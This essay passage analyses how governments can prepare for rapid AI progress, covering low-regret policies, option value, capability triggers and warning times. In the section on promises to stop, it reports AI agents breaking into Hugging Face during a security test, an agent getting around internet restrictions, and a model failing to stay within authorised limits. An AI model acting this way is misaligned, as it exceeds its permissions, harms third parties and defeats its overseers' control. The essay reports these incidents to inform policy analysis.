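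The model's recommendation of zero spending is not an argument against a $200 million security programme, because the model assumes that the first billion dollars reduces risk only slightly more than later billions. A few cheap measures may achieve far more per dollar. Shulman and Thornley argue more broadly that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without special weight for future generations. Planners can accept that argument without committing to a particular share of GDP.

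### Low-regret policies and resilience

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace", or deliberately slow, automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) responded in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they want the government to be able to do it.

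Their summary, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, sets five tests for any measure:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research proves unlikely.
- It doesn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
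- It doesn't create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

In the third test, a planner deletes the rapid case and sees what happens. A sceptic could accept many measures that pass it. One recommendation is that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would give companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including ones in models they use only internally. Companies would have to pay for some lawyers and record-keeping, but the reports would be useful even if progress stayed slow.

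Other recommendations are harder to call low-regret. One of the seven policy areas is extending America's lead over China, to gain time to manage risks and a stronger negotiating position. If China took more risks to catch up, extending the lead could do harm in the rapid case and still have drawbacks in the slow one.

The Institute for Progress also gives a reason to prepare that applies even without a jump. Disruption from AI could provoke a political backlash and badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. A frightening incident could do the same at any pace of progress, and a government with a considered plan would be less likely to improvise a bad one.

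Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend some of the same measures, though they are much more sceptical of rapid change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies because such limits are hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, concentrate power, and leave society exposed if one of those companies fails.

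Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when prevention fails. For example, if criminals use AI to find flaws in software, defenders can use it to find and repair them first. This doesn't require keeping every capable model away from criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. People who expect a jump tend to want these measures too.

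The two sides disagree most about open models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and wide access to AI for defence, but acknowledge that such policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. If capability grows slowly, a hospital's software supplier has years to fix the flaws a new model can exploit, but after a rapid jump it might have only weeks, and attackers would already have the model. A government that leaves out the rapid case therefore has good reason to encourage open releases, while one that includes it may want to delay the release of the most capable models.

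### Is preparation really cheap?

The case for preparing anyway is strongest if preparation takes few resources, but its budget can leave out the main one, which is the time of the few people who can test advanced AI. If a ministry has 40 of them and assigns 30 to plans for a rapid jump, only ten remain to check the systems that hospitals and banks already use. More money won't solve this quickly, because training more people takes years. Preparation takes far less time away from current systems if the same work serves both purposes, as when a team practises for a future crisis by testing current models for ordinary faults.

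Rules can also cost far more than the companies spend complying with them. In an invented example, a testing rule costs each of five large developers $20 million and would save $10 billion if a jump came. The total cost is $100 million, so the rule is worthwhile if the chance of a jump is above 1%. But suppose the rule also keeps out smaller companies, whose products would have been worth $1 billion a year to the public for five years. That raises the cost to $5.1 billion and the break-even probability to 51%.

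A regulator could avoid most of this by exempting companies that spend little on training. Whether the exemption is safe depends partly on whether the rapid case happens. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a model that costs $600 million to train this year will cost less than $100 million to train next year. A regulator that expected slower progress could keep the same spending threshold for several years, but one that took the rapid case seriously would have to review it at least annually.

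Emergency powers may do no harm until someone uses them, but they could do the most harm after a rapid jump, the scenario that justifies them. Control of the leading models might then bring lasting power, so a law that let a few officials take over those models could help them keep it. A Forethought estimate puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at 20–24% if AI research is automated by 2027 and no takeover follows. The government could instead take narrower powers, such as authority to shut down a data centre for 30 days, and require a vote in parliament for any extension. Drafting and debating such limits could take months, which a government might not have once a jump had begun.

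## Can planners wait for warning signs?

Many planners would rather wait for evidence than pay for preparations they may never need. Waiting makes sense if the evidence will come early enough to act on and nothing irreversible happens first.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by the economist Claude Henry from the same year showed when it is better to postpone an irreversible decision. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) sets out the basic model, in which society can develop a piece of land now, or preserve it and choose again later, when it knows more about the benefits.

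In a hypothetical example, a government decides whether to let a company publish a powerful model for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Publishing now brings a benefit of 5 in the first year. There is a 70% chance that defenders would gain more from the model than criminals would. If so, a published model is worth 40 in later years. Otherwise, it is worth −60.

| Choice | First year | Later years | Total |
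|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 5 | 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 | 15 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait a year and learn who gains more | 0 | 0.7 × 40 = 28 | 28 |

The government should publish now if it expects to learn nothing, and wait if it expects to find out. The difference between the last two rows, 18, is the option value. If B(1, θ) is the later benefit with publication, B(0, θ) is the later benefit without it, and θ (theta) stands for whatever the government doesn't yet know, then:

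option value = E[max(B(0, θ), B(1, θ))] − max(E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)])

E means the expected value. The option value is never negative and doesn't depend on risk aversion. But as Fisher points out, postponing a decision has this value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting.

Preparations can be irreversible too. Suppose a government can build a secure data centre that costs 20, saves 60 if a jump comes and is useless otherwise, and the chance of a jump is 40%. Building it now is worth 0.4 × 60 − 20 = 4. Waiting to find out whether a jump comes is worth 0.4 × (60 − 20) = 16, because the government then builds only if it needs to.

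According to *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing*, irreversible pollution damage is a reason for stronger or earlier action, while the sunk cost of a policy is a reason for weaker or later action. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

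The figure of 16 is also correct only if the government can finish the data centre after the news arrives. If the jump would do its damage before construction is finished, waiting is worth nothing, and the government should build now.

### How quickly to adopt a risky technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. A new technology improves faster than the old one but might prove disastrous, and if it did, some of the sectors that had adopted it could not switch back. In their example, the chance that a disaster lies ahead starts at 20%, and if there is one, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. On these figures, the estimated chance falls to 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40.

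The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least harm, and usually speed up as a disaster looks less likely. If half the sectors could not switch back and damage were one to five times a sector's output, full adoption would take about 40 years for a technology that improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years for one that improves 1.8 points faster.

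A more capable technology should be adopted more slowly here because the damage it could do grows with its abilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a short delay loses relatively little. This result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

A rapid jump would leave little time for this kind of learning. In the example, one quiet year lowers the estimated chance of disaster only from 20% to about 19%. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology, though they acknowledge that early use might teach more or add to the risk. In their model, a sector that hasn't adopted the technology suffers no damage from it, but thieves could use a stolen AI model against a hospital that had never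 bought one.

### When the developer knows more than the regulator

In that model, society as a whole learns, but an AI developer usually sees the warning signs first. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will learn, or how quickly. They look for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer learns. That rule is a fixed fee for taking part, no further charge up to a set limit, and a ban on going beyond it. For AI, the limit might be on the computing power used in training.

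Below the limit, the regulator avoids extra charges so that the developer responds fully to what it learns. The developer wants to go further than the regulator does, so if bad news leads the developer to stop, the regulator would want to stop too.

The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose both sides start out 80% confident that a technology is safe. Before moving to a more dangerous stage, the developer wants to be 85% confident and the regulator 95%. The developer runs tests that would expose just over half of unsafe technologies and finds no problems. Its confidence rises to 90%, so it continues, but a regulator with the same results would stop. Without a limit, this can happen again at each stage, and the regulator's worst-case loss can grow without bound. A tax that rises in proportion to development may not prevent this, though a steep enough one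 can.

A regulator who is also learning should raise or lower the limit, but only in response to its own evidence, so it needs staff who can assess the technology independently. The rule has some of maximin's pessimism, because it stops even a developer who has excellent evidence that going further is safe.

### The Thames Estuary plan

Flood planners have a practical method for deciding now what to do later. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how planners list possible actions, work out the conditions in which each would stop being good enough, and map which other actions they could switch to then. They also choose signposts, the indicators they will track, and triggers, the indicator values at which they will start a prepared action.

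The best-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London and the estuary from tidal floods. The Thames Barrier, London's main defence, began operating in 1982, almost 30 years after the North Sea flood of 1953, so the agency can't wait until the Barrier is inadequate before deciding what comes next.

The plan starts with steps that make sense in almost any future, such as maintaining and raising existing walls and reserving land for later defences. It leaves open whether to upgrade the Barrier or build a new one. The agency reviews the plan regularly and tracks signposts such as sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the Barrier closes. In its 2023 update, it moved the deadline for raising the walls upriver of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also set 2040 as the deadline for choosing the Barrier's successor,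 which should be working by 2070.

Planners can find a trigger by working backward from the point at which a defence becomes inadequate:

trigger level = limit − rate of rise × lead time

Suppose a defence will be inadequate once the sea has risen another 60 cm, and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 10 mm a year, work has to start when it has risen 30 cm. At 15 mm a year, work has to start at 15 cm. Planners can use an extreme scenario such as H++ to check whether their trigger would still be early enough.

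### How much warning is enough?

AI planners can use the same reasoning, except that AI capability tends to grow by doubling rather than by a fixed amount each year. Waiting works only if:

time from trigger to danger > detection delay + response time

Suppose a capability becomes dangerous three doublings after it reaches the trigger, and the government needs two months to detect that it has reached the trigger and 12 months to respond, for a total of 14.

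| Doubling time | Time from trigger to danger | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 months | 7 months |
| 4 months | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 months | None: 2 months late |
| 4 months, then halving each time | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 months | None: 7 months late |

The plan works only if the doubling time is longer than about 4.7 months. METR's estimates range from about three to six and a half months, so the plan would work on the slowest trend but not the fastest.

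The government could set the trigger lower. It would have to act when the capability is at a quarter of the dangerous level if the doubling time is seven months, or at about an eleventh if it is four months. If doublings take four months each until the last three, which speed up as in the bottom row, a trigger five doublings before the danger, at a thirty-second of the dangerous level, gives 15 months. People may find it hard to take a warning seriously when the capability is still so far from doing harm.

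Faster detection alone isn't enough. With a four-month doubling time, even instant detection would leave the government twelve months for a response that takes twelve months, with no margin for delay. But if preparation cut the response time to four months, detection and response would take six months in total, and the plan would work in all three cases.

### Promises to stop

AI developers use triggers too. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to add certain safeguards or stop if a model reaches a given capability. Mengesha describes the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as clear triggers, backed by firm promises to halt work or withhold a model if the safeguards aren't ready.

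Two of OpenAI's triggers were met less than seven months apart in 2026. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capability on 5 February, as a precaution. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the next level, Critical. A government that began a twelve-month response in February would have finished about five months after that announcement. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

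In February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. But it removes the pledge in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

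Experiments on climate cooperation suggest another reason promises may not be kept. Mengesha cites games in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among those who would prefer everyone to cooperate. Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds, which they would lose if they ignored their own triggers.

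Companies stopped some work in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

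On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Although Anthropic had weakened its pledge in February, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer.

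These cases suggest a company can stop its own work within days or weeks, so a pause needs much less warning than most other responses. A break-in is also harder to dispute than a test score. But the July warning was itself a harmful event. If the agents had copied a dangerous model to computers around the world, pausing training would not have removed those copies.

OpenAI acted earlier with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company shelved the model's planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is closer to how a trigger is meant to work, though outsiders could not have made the company act on the result.

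### When the tests run out

A capability trigger is useful only if a test can measure the capability at the trigger level. METR's time-horizon estimates, for example, are unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks.

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete a project that takes a person three months, or about 500 working hours. A trigger set three doublings earlier would be at about 62 hours, nearly four times METR's limit. A trigger at 16 hours would give five doublings of warning, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. But the best models have already passed 16 hours, so a government that adopted that trigger today would have to start responding immediately.

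METR could add longer tasks, but timing one person on one three-month project would take about as long as AI's time horizon takes to double on METR's fastest trend.

Other tests have run out even faster. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, among the tests on which AI remained well below expert level. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on its hardest tier, and Epoch AI declared that tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

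### Reassessment or automatic response?

Sarma and colleagues want governments to set concrete triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first trigger is beyond the range that METR can measure reliably, since even a two-week project takes 80 working hours.

The second warning sign may be close. In August 2026, AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development largely on its own. If that share kept rising as fast as it had since March, it would pass 50% in January 2027, though the company's measure isn't quite the same as RAND's.

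The same report warns against treating such indicators as tripwires that automatically trigger a response. AI has passed professional exams and reached the top of benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone has dramatically changed policy. Sarma and colleagues argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their meaning when AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

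In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) instead recommends that public bodies define triggers in advance that would automatically start stricter access controls, independent reviews or suspensions. Xavier's framework synthesizes other work, and nobody has yet tested it.

The trigger's false alarm rate matters a great deal. Suppose a jump begins in 4% of years, and a trigger detects 90% of jumps but also goes off in 10% of the other years. It goes off in 13.2% of all years, and a jump is under way in only 27% of those. An automatic response is worthwhile only if its break-even probability is below 27%. A month of tighter access to one model might qualify, but a government takeover of every large data centre probably would not. Mengesha adds that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax the standard.

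Reassessment avoids some of these mistakes but uses up warning time. A three-month review would extend the 14 months in the earlier example to 17. The plan would still work with a seven-month doubling time, but with a four-month doubling time it would be five months late instead of two. A government could reduce this problem by letting cheap, reversible measures start automatically while officials review the expensive ones.

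### What has to come before the warning

If the trigger gives twelve months of warning and detection takes two, any response that takes longer than ten months has to start before planners detect the trigger.

| Preparation | Time needed | Can it wait for a twelve-month warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a company's own training | Days or weeks | Yes |
| Technology for inspecting data centres | One to two years, in Alexander's estimate | No |
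| Payment system for displaced workers | Years of legislation and administration | No |
| Training new researchers through doctorates | Five or six years | No |

Governments also have to set up the means of detecting a warning before it comes. Sarma and colleagues say that governments need trusted access to advanced models before release and staff who can assess them. A government can wait to use an emergency power, but it needs the legal authority in advance. It also has to decide beforehand whether to allow an open release, since it can't recall the copies if a warning comes later.

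Planners can sometimes do part of the preparation now and leave the rest until a warning comes. The Thames plan reserves land long before anyone builds on it, and a government could similarly design the secure data centre and obtain permits in advance. Suppose this work costs 2 of the total 20 and takes eight of the twelve months. If the government does it now, it can finish the data centre within four months of a warning, which is soon enough for all three doubling patterns in the earlier table.

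If the chance of a jump is 40%, doing only the early work is worth 0.4 × (60 − 18) − 2 = 14.8, provided the trigger works. Building the whole data centre now is worth 4, and waiting without any preparation is worth nothing if the warning comes too late. The early work is worthwhile if the chance of a jump is above about 5%, while building the whole data centre now is worthwhile only if it is above 33%.
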